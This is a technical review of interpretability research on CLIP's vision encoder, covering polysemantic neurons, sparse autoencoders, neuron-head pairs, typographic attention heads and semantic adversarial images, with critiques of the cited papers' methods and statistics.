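The top common words for neuron 2914 were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". Its top ten images, out of a tenth of the validation set, show both cars and boats. When Gandelsman and colleagues extended the selection to 50 images for this neuron and three others, they found more concepts, which the top four texts don't cover.

The word list alone is weak evidence that a neuron is polysemantic, because matching pursuit tends to produce lists that mix topics. Suppose a neuron's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "car". That word accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the direction's squared length, and the other 64% is at right angles to "car". Matching pursuit picks the next word to fit this remainder, so that word will probably come from another topic, whether the remainder is a second concept or just noise.

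Decomposing even a random direction would produce a list of words. If the embeddings of 30,000 words were spread evenly over the 512 dimensions, their cosine similarities with a random direction would have a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. The best match would still reach about 0.18, and the next few words would be unrelated to it. CLIP's text embeddings are not spread evenly, so the real figure could be quite different. Decomposing random directions would provide that figure, but the paper lacks this control both here and in the reconstruction test. Gandelsman and colleagues publish the signs of the weights but not their sizes, so readers can't check whether "yacht" fits neuron 2914 much better than chance. They also don't count the concepts per neuron.

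### Comparing the two text pools

The two text pools allow a partial check. If a concept appears in both the common words and the image descriptions, it is less likely to be an accident of one pool. Three other layer-9 neurons show how much the results vary (image descriptions shortened):

| Neuron | Common words | Image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 391 | + woodworking; − swelling; + cedar; + heirloom | + a wooden sled; + a wooden cutting board; + beach accessories; − a syringe and surgical mask |
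| 1517 | + bus; − filings; − percussion; + wheelchairs | + a chair with a foot pedal; − a breed's intelligence; − snow-capped mountains; + graffiti on a train |
| 2137 | + refreshments; + gelatin; + sour; + cosmopolitan | + a lime garnish; + candies in glass containers; − lifeboat equipment; + a melting popsicle |

Neuron 1517 is a better example of unrelated concepts in one neuron than neurons 391 and 2137, because both lists include a large vehicle (a bus, a train) and a special kind of chair. Neuron 391 looks like a neuron for wood, and neuron 2137 like one for sweets and drinks, so neither is an obvious case.

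By this standard, the word lists for neuron 2914 support only the car concept. The image descriptions include a stretch limousine, which fits "motorhome" and "cabriolet", but none of the top four mentions a boat. They also include a pinstriped suit and a celebrity, so the neuron might have a single theme of wealth or glamour, although "motorhome" doesn't fit that theme very well.

### What the images add

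The images are better evidence for the boat concept. Gandelsman and colleagues chose them by the length of the neuron's effect, without using any text, so the images and words independently support each other.

However, the number of concepts in the top images depends partly on the dataset. A tenth of the validation set is 5,000 images, or about five for each of the 1,000 classes, so even a neuron that responded only to limousines would have about 45 other images in its top 50. This matters less for the boats in the top ten, since ImageNet has several classes of car, so a general car neuron could have filled all ten places. The additional concepts in the top 50 are more doubtful. But 50 images are 1% of the 5,000, within the roughly 2% for which a neuron's effect seems to matter.

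The images also don't show the direction of the effect. The neuron could push the embeddings of car and boat images in the same direction, or it could push car images towards "car" through some attention heads and boat images towards "boat" through others. Either way, its effect would be large on both kinds of image. Comparing its average effect on the car images with its average effect on the boat images could distinguish the two cases.

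### Counting concepts with people and models

Later researchers have tested ways of judging polysemanticity that the neuron paper lacks, using the images that activate a unit instead of text decompositions. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), participants looked at a unit's example images and decided whether they showed one concept, two, or three or more. About half the time, the researchers mixed images from two fairly monosemantic units so that they knew the answer. They used the responses to check a polysemanticity score computed by a model. The same test would work for the top images of CLIP's neurons.

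*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) counts the concepts in individual neurons by clustering the image patches that most activate each neuron in one layer of a vision network. Among neurons that scored high on the paper's polysemanticity index, the vast majority had two or three clusters, and very few had four or five. One neuron's patches split roughly 54 to 44 between two clusters. Because the count leaves out neurons with low scores, it doesn't show how common polysemantic neurons are.

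Dravid and colleagues studied MLP neurons in OpenCLIP, the same kind of unit as neuron 2914. They separated "Rosetta neurons", which have a counterpart in another, independently trained model that is active on the same parts of the same images, from neurons with no such counterpart. They took five sets of 100 neurons from each group. For each neuron, they gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, the 20 images that most activate the neuron, with maps of where the neuron is active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all 20.

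The share of neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. A model with ten times as many neurons has only about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so the non-Rosetta neurons, which become more polysemantic as models grow, make up a growing share of the network.

When Dravid and colleagues increased the number of images the judge sees from 2 to 50, the share of neurons judged monosemantic fell, levelling off at around 20 images. Gandelsman and colleagues used ten, which may make their neurons look more monosemantic than they are. In a test of the judge's accuracy, it saw a neuron's top images and then predicted which of ten new images would activate the neuron. It got 79% right, where guessing would get 50%. This tests whether the judge can find the pattern in the images, but not whether a person would agree with its yes-or-no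 verdicts.

### Broad categories and ambiguous words

A mixed list may also come from related concepts that belong to a broader category. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the concept is "mammals" and polysemantic if each species is a separate concept. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a neuron that responds to both donuts and carrots as polysemantic, although both are food.

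Neuron 2914 has the same problem, since cars and boats are both vehicles. If the neuron tracks vehicles in general, it should also have large effects on trains, bicycles and aeroplanes, all of which are in ImageNet. The case for two separate concepts is stronger if it has large effects on cars and boats but not on other vehicles.

The ambiguity may also be in the words. "Cosmopolitan" looks out of place in the list for neuron 2137, but it is also a cocktail. "Cirrus", in the list for neuron 2914, is a type of cloud, but also a Chrysler car and a manufacturer of light aircraft. CLIP gives each word one embedding for all its senses, so a neuron can write towards a word because of one sense while a reader thinks of another. One could test this by comparing the neuron's direction with longer texts, such as "a cosmopolitan cocktail" and "a cosmopolitan city".

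Conversely, one visual feature can have two names. Dreyer and colleagues found a component in CLIP that is active for both the letter O and the digit 0, which differ in meaning but have almost the same shape.

### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons mix features, researchers can look for a different unit that doesn't. The main alternative is the feature of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector x inside the network as:

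x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b

The vectors v and b are the same for all images. The activations a change with the image, and only a few are non-zero. Training adjusts the autoencoder so that the sum is as close as possible to x. A common way to limit the number of non-zero activations is to keep only the k largest and set the rest to zero.

In the two-neuron example above, an autoencoder could learn three features with directions (1, 0) for cars, (0, 1) for snow and (1, 1) for ships. If it can use only one feature per image, it represents the activations (1, 1) as a ship, and each feature has a single meaning. It would still represent a car in the snow as a ship, because both images produce the activations (1, 1).

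Unlike neurons, these features are not parts of CLIP, and they depend on training settings such as the number of features and k. The sum also leaves some of x unexplained.

### How much cleaner the features are

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much autoencoders help. They trained them on the class token of CLIP's ViT-L/14 and gave every unit a monosemanticity score, which is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how active the unit is on both:

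score = Σ aₙ aₘ · sim(n, m) / Σ aₙ aₘ

The sums run over all pairs of different images n and m, and the activations are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. This looks like a misprint, because a feature that is active on few images could then never reach the scores of up to 1.00 in the results.)

Suppose two photographs of cars have a similarity of 0.8, and a photograph of a boat has a similarity of 0.1 with each of them. A unit that is fully active on the cars and inactive on the boat scores 0.8, while a unit that is fully active on all three scores (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.33.

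Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by having 71 people compare the top images of 1,000 pairs of units and choose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score for 79% of pairs. Agreement was only slightly better than chance when the two scores were close, and above 90% when they were far apart.

The table shows the average scores for the output of CLIP's final projection. The ranges cover two types of autoencoder of different sizes.

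| Model used to compare images | Original channels | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.0135 | 0.12–0.23 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.4812 | 0.54–0.62 |

Measured with DINOv2, the features appear to be 9 to 17 times as monosemantic as the original channels, but with CLIP the ratio is at most 1.3. The ratios differ because CLIP gives even unrelated photographs a fairly high similarity. The original channels all have nearly the same score, which is probably close to the average similarity of random pairs. The features close 11–22% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score of 1 with DINOv2, and 11–27% with CLIP. They are clearly more focused on average, but most are far from responding to only one kind of image.

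The improvement doesn't come only from having more features, because about 90% of the features already scored better in an autoencoder with as many features as the original layer had channels. This fits the earlier point that a neuron can be polysemantic even when there is no shortage of neurons.

The choice of k, the number of active features per image, matters more. With k = 1, the average score was 0.37, but the autoencoder explained only 31% of the variance in CLIP's vectors. With k = 50, it explained 75%, but the average score fell to 0.07.

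Dreyer and colleagues' results also suggest that many features are not clean. Of the 30,000 autoencoder features they trained on the final class token of ViT-L/14, 17,455 were active on at least 20 images. Most of those had low "clarity", meaning their top images didn't look much alike. Features with stronger activations tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.75. The features received 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for principal components. This comparison favours the autoencoder, because the class token has 1,024 dimensions and so at most 1,024 principal components.

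None of these numbers measures how much cleaner autoencoder features are than neurons such as 2914. Pach and colleagues' "neurons" are single entries of the class token's vector or of the final embedding, not MLP neurons. Dravid and colleagues judged MLP neurons but no autoencoder features. Giving the same judge the top images of both MLP neurons and autoencoder features would allow a direct comparison.

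### Ambiguous class names

Dreyer and colleagues also used their features to find images that CLIP matches to the wrong class name. The name itself was often the cause. For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine.

They used ViT-B/16 and a fifth of the ImageNet training images. For each class, they estimated how much each feature normally contributes to the similarity between the image and the class name. In images from other classes that also scored highly for that name, they flagged features that contributed more than three standard deviations above their usual amount. Suppose a feature for construction machinery contributes 0.01 on average to the score for "crane" on photographs of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A contribution of 0.06 on a photograph of a building site is five standard deviations above the average, so the feature is flagged.

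After reviewing the flagged features by hand, they sorted the failures into four kinds:

| Kind of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Text visible in the image | 21 |
| Spurious correlations (such as objects that often appear with the class) | 57 |

In the "crane" example, the feature for machinery can be monosemantic, but the error still occurs because the text embedding of "crane" is close to both birds and machines. A polysemantic neuron would cause a similar error because its own direction is close to two concepts.

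Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether using ImageNet's full class names instead of shortened ones would help. They measured the probability that a random image of the right class scored higher than a random misleading one. The full names raised this probability by 13.5 percentage points for words with several meanings and by 6 points for compound nouns, but made no difference for spurious correlations. The image encoder was the same in both cases, so at least part of the ambiguity must have been in the short names.

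## Splitting a neuron's effect by attention head

A neuron's second-order effect is a sum over all the later attention heads, so some of the mixing of concepts in a neuron could come from that sum. Bu and Gandelsman kept the heads separate and studied neuron-head pairs, each of which is one neuron's contribution through one head. They worked on CLIP's convolutional ResNet models, mainly RN50x16.

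### Why the transformer method does not carry over

A ResNet also adds the output of each block to a running sum, but after every addition it applies ReLU, a non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the earlier blocks have brought one entry of the sum to 2, and the next block adds −3. ReLU turns the result, −1, into 0. The contributions no longer add up to the value the model uses, so one can't write the image embedding as a sum with one term per layer.

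The last step is an exception. After the final convolutional block, the model has a grid of image locations with one activation per neuron at each location. (A neuron here is one channel of that block, after its ReLU.) The model treats the locations as tokens, prepends a class token that is their average, and adds position embeddings. A single attention layer, the attention pooling, then turns the class token into the image embedding. No ReLU follows, so the embedding is an exact sum:

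image embedding = Σₙ Σₕ sₙₕ vₙₕ, where sₙₕ = Σᵢ aₕᵢ pₙᵢ

Here n indexes the neurons, h the heads and i the tokens. As in the transformer formula, s is an average of the neuron's values weighted by the head's attention, although p now includes the position embedding. The vector v is the neuron's row of the head's OV matrix. RN50x16 has 48 heads and about 147,000 neuron-head pairs, which implies about 3,072 neurons.

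The neuron-head pairs add up to the whole embedding, whereas the second-order effects in ViT-B/32 leave out direct effects and longer routes. But the pairs cover only the last layer, so the method can't be used to trace what the earlier convolutional blocks compute.

Bu and Gandelsman found that the class token always attends very strongly to the last token, which is in a corner of the grid. They found fewer than 18 neurons that affect the strength of this attention. A pair's contribution may therefore depend heavily on the neuron's value in that corner.

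### One direction per pair, several per neuron

Bu and Gandelsman measured how many directions each neuron needs by running the same kind of approximation test as on ViT-B/32, but with up to four principal components per neuron. They repeated the test on the larger RN50x64.

| Approximation | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
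| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0% | not reported |

The paper presents the result for neuron-head pairs as a finding, but it follows from the formula, which gives each pair one fixed direction. The unchanged accuracy confirms that the calculation works but does not show anything more about what CLIP learned.

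A neuron in RN50x16 could write along up to 48 directions, one per head, and the algebra doesn't determine how many of them matter. In experiments, keeping only one direction per neuron lowers classification accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, and keeping four recovers 3.1 of those points. ResNet neurons therefore write along several directions that matter for classification, but far fewer than 48.

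Four directions per neuron also describe the layer with about 12,000 directions instead of 147,000, but lose 0.7 points. The case for using pairs depends less on how well they reconstruct the embedding than on whether they are easier to interpret.

### Which pairs matter

Bu and Gandelsman ranked the pairs by the average length of their longest contributions over 1,000 ImageNet images. When they kept the top 20% (about 29,000 pairs) and mean-ablated the rest, accuracy fell by only about 5 points. The pattern was the same for RN50x64.

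This is different from the sparsity in ViT-B/32, where a different set of neurons mattered for each image. In the ResNet test, the same 20% of pairs are used for every image, and the other 80% never contribute anything specific to an image.

Keeping 10% of the pairs also gave accuracy nearly 38 points higher than keeping 10% of the whole neurons. Part of this gap is expected, because keeping a neuron means keeping all 48 of its pairs, including the useless ones, while choosing the same number of pairs freely can always give the same set or a better one. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the useful pairs are spread over many neurons, each of which matters through only some of the heads.

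### Butterflies and butterfly clothing

The researchers described each pair with the sparse text decomposition that Gandelsman and colleagues used for neurons, choosing words from the 30,000 most common in English. The table shows the top three words for three neurons and for one pair from each.

| Unit | Top words and weights |
|---|---|
| Neuron 624 | wings (+1.73), butterfly (+1.69), kite (+1.20) |
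| Neuron 624 through head 21 | butterfly (+2.64), roses (−1.17), grizzlies (+0.91) |
| Neuron 2384 | kobe (+1.00), alfa (−0.98), redmond (+0.91) |
| Neuron 2384 through head 35 | routers (+2.10), tutorials (−0.99), spur (−0.94) |
| Neuron 1300 | smileys (+1.60), masterpieces (+1.31), affiliated (+1.16) |
| Neuron 1300 through head 46 | cnn (+1.26), cto (−1.25), varsity (−0.99) |

Splitting by head helps most clearly for neuron 2384. This neuron has its largest effect on images of routers, but its own words don't mention them, while "routers" is the top word for the pair. For neuron 1300, whose images show people, the pair's words are no better than the neuron's. Bu and Gandelsman took the second and third examples from four random pairs, but they picked the butterfly pair because its direction was the closest of all to the word "butterfly".

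The top images for neuron 624 show butterflies in general, while the top images for its pair with head 21 show clothing with butterflies on it. The researchers call this a sub-concept of the neuron's concept. But none of the pair's words suggest clothing, and the pair's direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing".

The formula suggests why the words and images don't match. The words describe the vector v, which is the same for every image, while the top images are those with the largest s. An image has a large s if neuron 624 is active in the places where head 21 attends. If head 21 attends mostly to clothing, the pair will write "butterfly" into the embedding mainly when there is a butterfly on a shirt. The words would then correctly describe what the pair writes, and the top images would show when it does so.

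Because text couldn't reveal the sub-concepts, the researchers searched for more of them with images. They randomly picked six neurons from a pool of thirty whose directions each closely matched an English word. They used ChatGPT to compare the top images of each neuron-head pair with those of the neuron, determine whether the pair showed a sub-concept, and describe it. They then inspected about five of the 48 pairs for each neuron and found several sub-concepts for every neuron.

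This procedure doesn't show how common sub-concepts are, since the researchers chose neurons with clear meanings and then looked at promising neuron-head pairs. It also lacks a control. A neuron must be active on a pair's top images, so these tend to look like a subset of the neuron's images, and ChatGPT might find a theme in a random subset too.

### Are pairs less polysemantic?

Bu and Gandelsman measured a unit's polysemanticity by the inertia of its top ten images, which is the sum of the squared distances between the images' embeddings and their centre. With embeddings of length 1, this equals 9 · (1 − c), where c is the average cosine similarity between two of the images. The inertia is 1.8 if c is 0.8 and 4.5 if c is 0.5, so a lower value means the images are more alike.

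They report that "by raw count" far more neuron-head pairs than neurons have low inertia. But there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so this would be true even if the same proportion of each had low inertia. They would need to compare proportions to show that a typical pair is less polysemantic than a typical neuron.

The ten images also came from a set of only 1,000, about one per ImageNet class, so even a unit with a single narrow concept would have unrelated images among its top ten.

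The researchers state that neuron-head pairs remain polysemantic. Even their chosen examples include images that don't fit, such as the sixth image for the butterfly pair. This is to be expected given the size of the heads. In standard attention, the heads divide the layer's width equally, so each head in RN50x16 works through 3,072 / 48 = 64 dimensions. All 3,072 neurons must share those dimensions, so their vectors through one head can't all point in unrelated directions.

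### Monitoring a dataset

Bu and Gandelsman used pairs to track how the content of a dataset changes. They grouped Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs, by year. For a concept such as "yellow", they chose the five pairs whose directions were closest to the word, then divided the length of those pairs' contributions by the length of the image embedding. The averages for each year roughly followed the true proportion of yellow cars.

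The average point-biserial correlation, which relates a yes-or-no property to a number, was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". One forward pass per image gives the contributions of every pair, so the same run could track thousands of other concepts.

The evidence covers two concepts in one dataset. The researchers don't report whether the pairs do better than the obvious alternative of comparing each photograph's whole embedding with the text "a yellow car".

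### Splitting heads without neurons

Several papers from 2026 split the attention heads of CLIP's vision transformers in other ways. *TraceCLIP* (2026) separates the contribution of each image patch through each head and then sums over the heads. This shows which part of the image a contribution came from, but not which neuron produced it.

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) object that describing whole heads is too coarse and that descriptions based on activations depend on the dataset. They use only the weights, applying singular value decomposition to split a head's OV matrix into up to 64 pairs of directions. In each pair, the head reads one direction from a token and writes the other. In ViT-L/14, one head's strongest writing direction corresponds to the colour red, and another's corresponds to winter.

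These directions are closely related to neuron-head pairs. If we ignore layer normalisation, a neuron's vector through a head is a weighted sum of the head's writing directions, and each weight depends on how well the neuron's output vector matches the corresponding reading direction. A neuron that matched only the reading direction for "red" would form a clean pair with that head, while one that matched ten would form a mixed pair. Gentile and colleagues leave MLP layers to future work, so they don't test how many directions a typical neuron matches.

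The researchers describe each direction with a version of matching pursuit that favours words similar to those already chosen. This avoids odd combinations such as "butterfly" and "grizzlies", but it also makes every list look coherent, even if the direction has no single meaning. The interventions are better evidence. On Waterbirds, a set of birds pictured against the wrong backgrounds, removing the directions whose words described backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing whole heads, a coarser intervention, gave most of that gain, raising accuracy to 68.0%.

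Some properties may not be confined to a few heads. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, looked for heads in ViT-L/14 that carry gender and age bias when CLIP identifies people's professions. Mean-ablating four late heads reduced their measure of gender bias only from 0.381 to 0.362, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating random heads from the same layers didn't have this effect. Ablating the heads they identified for age bias had weaker and less consistent effects.

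### Heads that respond to written text

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, study why a written word can override what a photograph shows. They argue that earlier decompositions, including both papers by Gandelsman and colleagues, ignore either how a head moves information between locations or how different heads do different things. Only the second criticism applies to the second-order effect, because its formula weights every token by the head's attention but then sums over heads.

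Their alternative is a sparse autoencoder variant with a separate encoder for each head, so that every feature belongs to one head. They trained it on the last 20% of layers in five OpenCLIP vision transformers and scored the features in two ways:

- The clarity score is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature. Features for written text score low, because product labels, book covers and watermarks appear in otherwise unrelated photographs.
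- The text attribution score uses images with added text. It measures how much of a feature's activation comes from the patches that contain the text.

The text attribution score is a patch's attention weight times the difference between the patch's value for the feature and the head's attention-weighted average of those values. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a text patch with a value of 2 and an object patch with a value of 0. The average is 1, so the text patch scores 0.5 · (2 − 1) = 0.5. The object patch scores −0.5, which the method sets to zero, so the text patch receives all of the attribution.

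The researchers averaged these scores over each head's features to find the heads that respond to text. In those heads, they moved all of the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself. The table shows the percentage of objects that CLIP classified correctly, averaged over the five models.

| Images | Unchanged model | Heads chosen by clarity | Heads chosen by text attribution |
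|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, no added text | 81.5 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| RTA-100, misleading text | 55.1 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| Disentangling, sticky notes | 45.6 | 82.4 | 75.8 |
| PAINT, sticky notes | 55.1 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| Edited ImageNet-100, misleading text | 57.7 | 75.3 | 76.7 |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling, which has only 171 images. The abstract reports a drop of up to 1% on ordinary photographs, which is true of the averages. In the largest model, however, switching off the heads chosen by clarity caused a drop of 3.3 points. Switching off a head only on images where its output was unusually large reduced the drop to 0.4 points.

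The gains depend on which heads are switched off. Liu and colleagues also switched off twenty random sets of late heads in each model, each the same size as the set chosen by clarity. On the edited ImageNet images, the average change for the random sets ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points, compared with gains of 12.8 to 23.3 points for the heads chosen by clarity.

These heads respond to how writing looks, not what it means. Scrambled letters and real words gave similar rankings of the heads, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14. In ViT-B/16, even a plain border gave a fairly similar ranking, so some of its "text" heads may respond to borders in general.

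The paper's controls also limit the case for splitting by head. An ordinary dictionary of the same size, trained on all heads together, reconstructed the layers' outputs better. With text attribution, it ranked the heads about as accurately as the split version did. Splitting improved the ranking by clarity score, whose correlation with the heads' measured effects in ViT-B/16 was 0.71 with separate encoders and 0.49 without.

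Learned features may not even be necessary. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the trained features with random directions in each head's output and applied the same text attribution score. Finding the heads took under a minute per model, and average accuracy on RTA-100 rose from 55.1% to 71.7%, compared with 70.8% for the trained version. For this task, which head attends to text seems to matter much more than the exact direction inside the head.

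The clarity score and the inertia measure for neuron-head pairs share a weakness. Both depend on the average similarity of a unit's top images, and CLIP gives photographs similar embeddings if the same word appears in them. When Liu and colleagues added text from a set of only five words to the images used for scoring, the correlation between the clarity ranking and the heads' measured effects fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16. When they compared the same images with DINOv2, which was trained without text, the correlation stayed between 0.48 and 0.70 in every condition. Repeating the inertia measurement with DINOv2 would show whether any neuron-head pairs score well only because their top images share a word.

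## Generating images that CLIP misclassifies

Gandelsman and colleagues used their neuron descriptions to generate images that CLIP mislabels. If a neuron is associated with two unrelated concepts, adding an object from one to a picture may push the picture's embedding towards the other. In their example, CLIP's neurons link "elephant" with "dog", so CLIP might label a picture of a cat next to an elephant as "dog". Such a picture is a semantic adversarial image, an ordinary-looking picture that CLIP mislabels because of what it shows, without any hidden changes to its pixels.

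### Choosing neurons for a pair of classes

The attack works on two classes at a time. The picture shows an object of class c₁, and the attack succeeds if CLIP prefers c₂. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two classes, but the procedure only makes sense in this order.) The researchers begin with the classification direction:

v = text embedding of c₂ − text embedding of c₁

The dot product of an image embedding with v is the image's score for c₂ minus its score for c₁, so CLIP classifies the image as c₂ if this number is positive.

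Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and a picture of a cat has a similarity of 0.26 with "cat" and 0.22 with "dog". Its dot product with v is then 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04. A neuron that moves the embedding by x · r changes this dot product by x · ⟨v, r⟩. If ⟨v, r⟩ is 0.30 and x is 0.1, the neuron adds 0.03, which leaves −0.01, and CLIP still classifies the picture as "cat". A second neuron with the same effect would raise the dot product to 0.02 and change the label to "dog".

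The researchers pick the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 with the largest absolute value of ⟨v, r⟩, which is about 1% of the 9,216 neurons in those layers. They use the absolute value because the sign of a neuron direction is arbitrary. This selection depends only on directions, so a neuron can be among the 100 even if it has little effect on the embeddings of most images.

### The contribution score

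Each of the 30,000 common words in the text pool then gets a contribution score:

score of word j = Σₙ γⱼ,ₙ · ⟨v, rₙ⟩

The sum runs over the 100 neurons, and γⱼ,ₙ is the word's weight in neuron n's sparse text decomposition. A word scores highly if it has a large weight in neurons that are closely aligned with v.

Suppose there are only two neurons, with alignments of 0.30 and −0.20, and that the weights of "elephant" are 0.5 in the first and −0.4 in the second:

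0.30 × 0.5 + (−0.20) × (−0.4) = 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23

A word with a weight of 0.5 in both neurons would score only 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, because the second neuron's alignment with v has the opposite sign.

The score doesn't depend on the sign of each neuron's direction. Reversing the second neuron's direction turns −0.20 into 0.20 and −0.4 into 0.4, so their product is still 0.08.

But the contribution score also ignores which way a neuron pushes the embedding. An active neuron pushes mostly one way. If the second neuron pushes along −r when active, it moves the embedding towards both "elephant" and "dog", and its 0.08 reflects a real link between them. If it pushes along +r, it moves the embedding away from both. An elephant in the picture then probably won't activate the neuron, so the 0.08 doesn't correspond to any push towards "dog". Gandelsman and colleagues could separate the two cases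 by checking which way each neuron's largest effects point, but they don't describe such a check. Some of the high-scoring words may therefore be useless for the attack.

### From words to pictures

The rest of the procedure turns the words into images:

1. The researchers remove synonyms of c₂ from the list automatically, using a model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and keep the 25 words with the highest scores.
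2. They give these words and the name of c₁ to LLaMA 3, a language model from Meta, and ask for 50 short scene descriptions. Each has to name c₁, use as many of the words as possible and avoid c₂.
3. They discard descriptions that name c₂ anyway and choose ten of the rest at random.
4. DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model from Stability AI, generates ten images from each description, which makes 100 images.
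5. The researchers look through the images and remove those that contain a c₂ object or lack a c₁ object.

The researchers don't use CLIP in these steps after computing the neuron directions and their decompositions. They don't test images on CLIP to select the ones that fool it, or adjust any image to make it more misleading. They describe the attack as needing no optimisation and little computation.

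### Results on five pairs of classes

The experiment used five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten everyday categories. For each pair, the researchers ran the procedure three times on ViT-B/32 and compared it with three baselines:

- **Random neurons** replaces the 100 chosen neurons with 100 random ones.
- **Indirect effects** uses text decompositions of the neurons' indirect effects instead of their second-order effects.
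- **Similar words** uses no neurons and gives the language model the words whose text embeddings are most similar to v.

The table shows how many images out of 100 fooled CLIP, as the mean and standard deviation over the three runs.

| True class → wrong class | Second-order effects | Similar words | Indirect effects | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 (±0.5) | 3.3 (±0.9) | 6.3 (±4.8) | 0.3 (±0.5) |
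| Bird → frog | 8.0 (±4.5) | 5.0 (±2.9) | 1.0 (±1.4) | 0.3 (±0.5) |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 (±0.9) | 0.0 (±0.0) | 0.0 (±0.0) | 0.0 (±0.0) |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 (±4.5) | 1.3 (±0.9) | 0.0 (±0.0) | 1.3 (±1.9) |

For the fifth pair, horse → automobile, CLIP misclassified 5.3 out of 100 images (±1.9) generated by the second-order method, again the method's best result against the baselines.

Images generated from second-order descriptions fooled CLIP most often on every pair, but the attack usually failed. CLIP still classified 92 to 95% of the images correctly on four of the five pairs, and about 77% on dog → deer. The classifier had only two classes to choose from, so these rates don't show how often CLIP would pick c₂ if it had more options.

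Dog → deer and ship → truck are the clearest results. The spread for dog → deer is consistent with runs of 22, 23 and 23 fooled images, while no baseline averaged more than 6.3. For ship → truck, no baseline fooled CLIP in 300 images. The bird → frog result is much weaker, with 24 fooled images out of 300 against 15 for the similar-words baseline, and the spreads of the two methods overlap. For ship → automobile, the spread overlaps that of the random neurons, although the averages are further apart.

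The 100 images in a run aren't independent either, because they come from only ten descriptions. If one description produces a scene that confuses CLIP, it can supply up to ten successes, enough to account for a rate of 5 to 8 in 100 by itself. The paper doesn't report how many descriptions led to at least one success, which would help in judging the results.

The researchers tested five of the 90 possible ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and don't explain how they chose those five. They also show images designed to make CLIP confuse a stop sign with a yield sign or a crossroads. These examples show that such errors occur, but the researchers give no success rates for them.

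### What the attack tests

The attack is a harder test of the neuron descriptions than the earlier checks because it uses the descriptions to predict how the complete, unmodified model will respond to new images. If the descriptions were unrelated to what the neurons contribute to the image embedding, the chosen neurons should do no better than random ones.

The attack works only if the word describes something the neuron writes towards, that thing activates the neuron when it appears in an image, and the text-to-image model draws it. The second condition can fail even when the first holds, because what activates a neuron can differ from what it writes, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in language models.

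Gandelsman and colleagues also suggest that a neuron that writes towards one concept may stay inactive when another neuron writes towards a different concept, which would make the attack less effective. The low success rates are therefore weak evidence against the descriptions, while the gap between the chosen and the random neurons is moderate evidence for them.

The comparison with the indirect-effects baseline supports the second-order method more narrowly, showing that words from second-order effects make better attacks than words from indirect effects. This is unsurprising, since a single direction captures little of the indirect effects and its text decomposition therefore misses most of these effects.

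The similar-words baseline matters more because anyone with CLIP's text encoder can find the words closest to v without studying the image encoder. If those words had worked as well, the neurons would have added nothing. The similar words did worse on every pair, but on bird → frog the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Other reasons why the images might work

The researchers attribute the errors to concepts that share a neuron. They support this with heatmaps of the published examples, in which the added objects contribute most to the wrong label and the c₁ object contributes least. This makes it less likely that CLIP mistook a badly drawn dog for a deer. But the heatmaps cover selected images, and they show which parts of the picture mattered, not which neurons were responsible.

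Scene context is another possible explanation. Deer often appear in forests, and the word "forest" would pass the filter because it isn't a synonym for "deer". CLIP might classify a dog among trees as a deer because its training captions linked forests with deer. Spurious cues would still cause this error, and some neuron would presumably encode the link, but the error wouldn't require a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts.

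CLIP is sensitive to an object's surroundings. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place the objects in 20 different settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell by 23.8 percentage points on average. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others.

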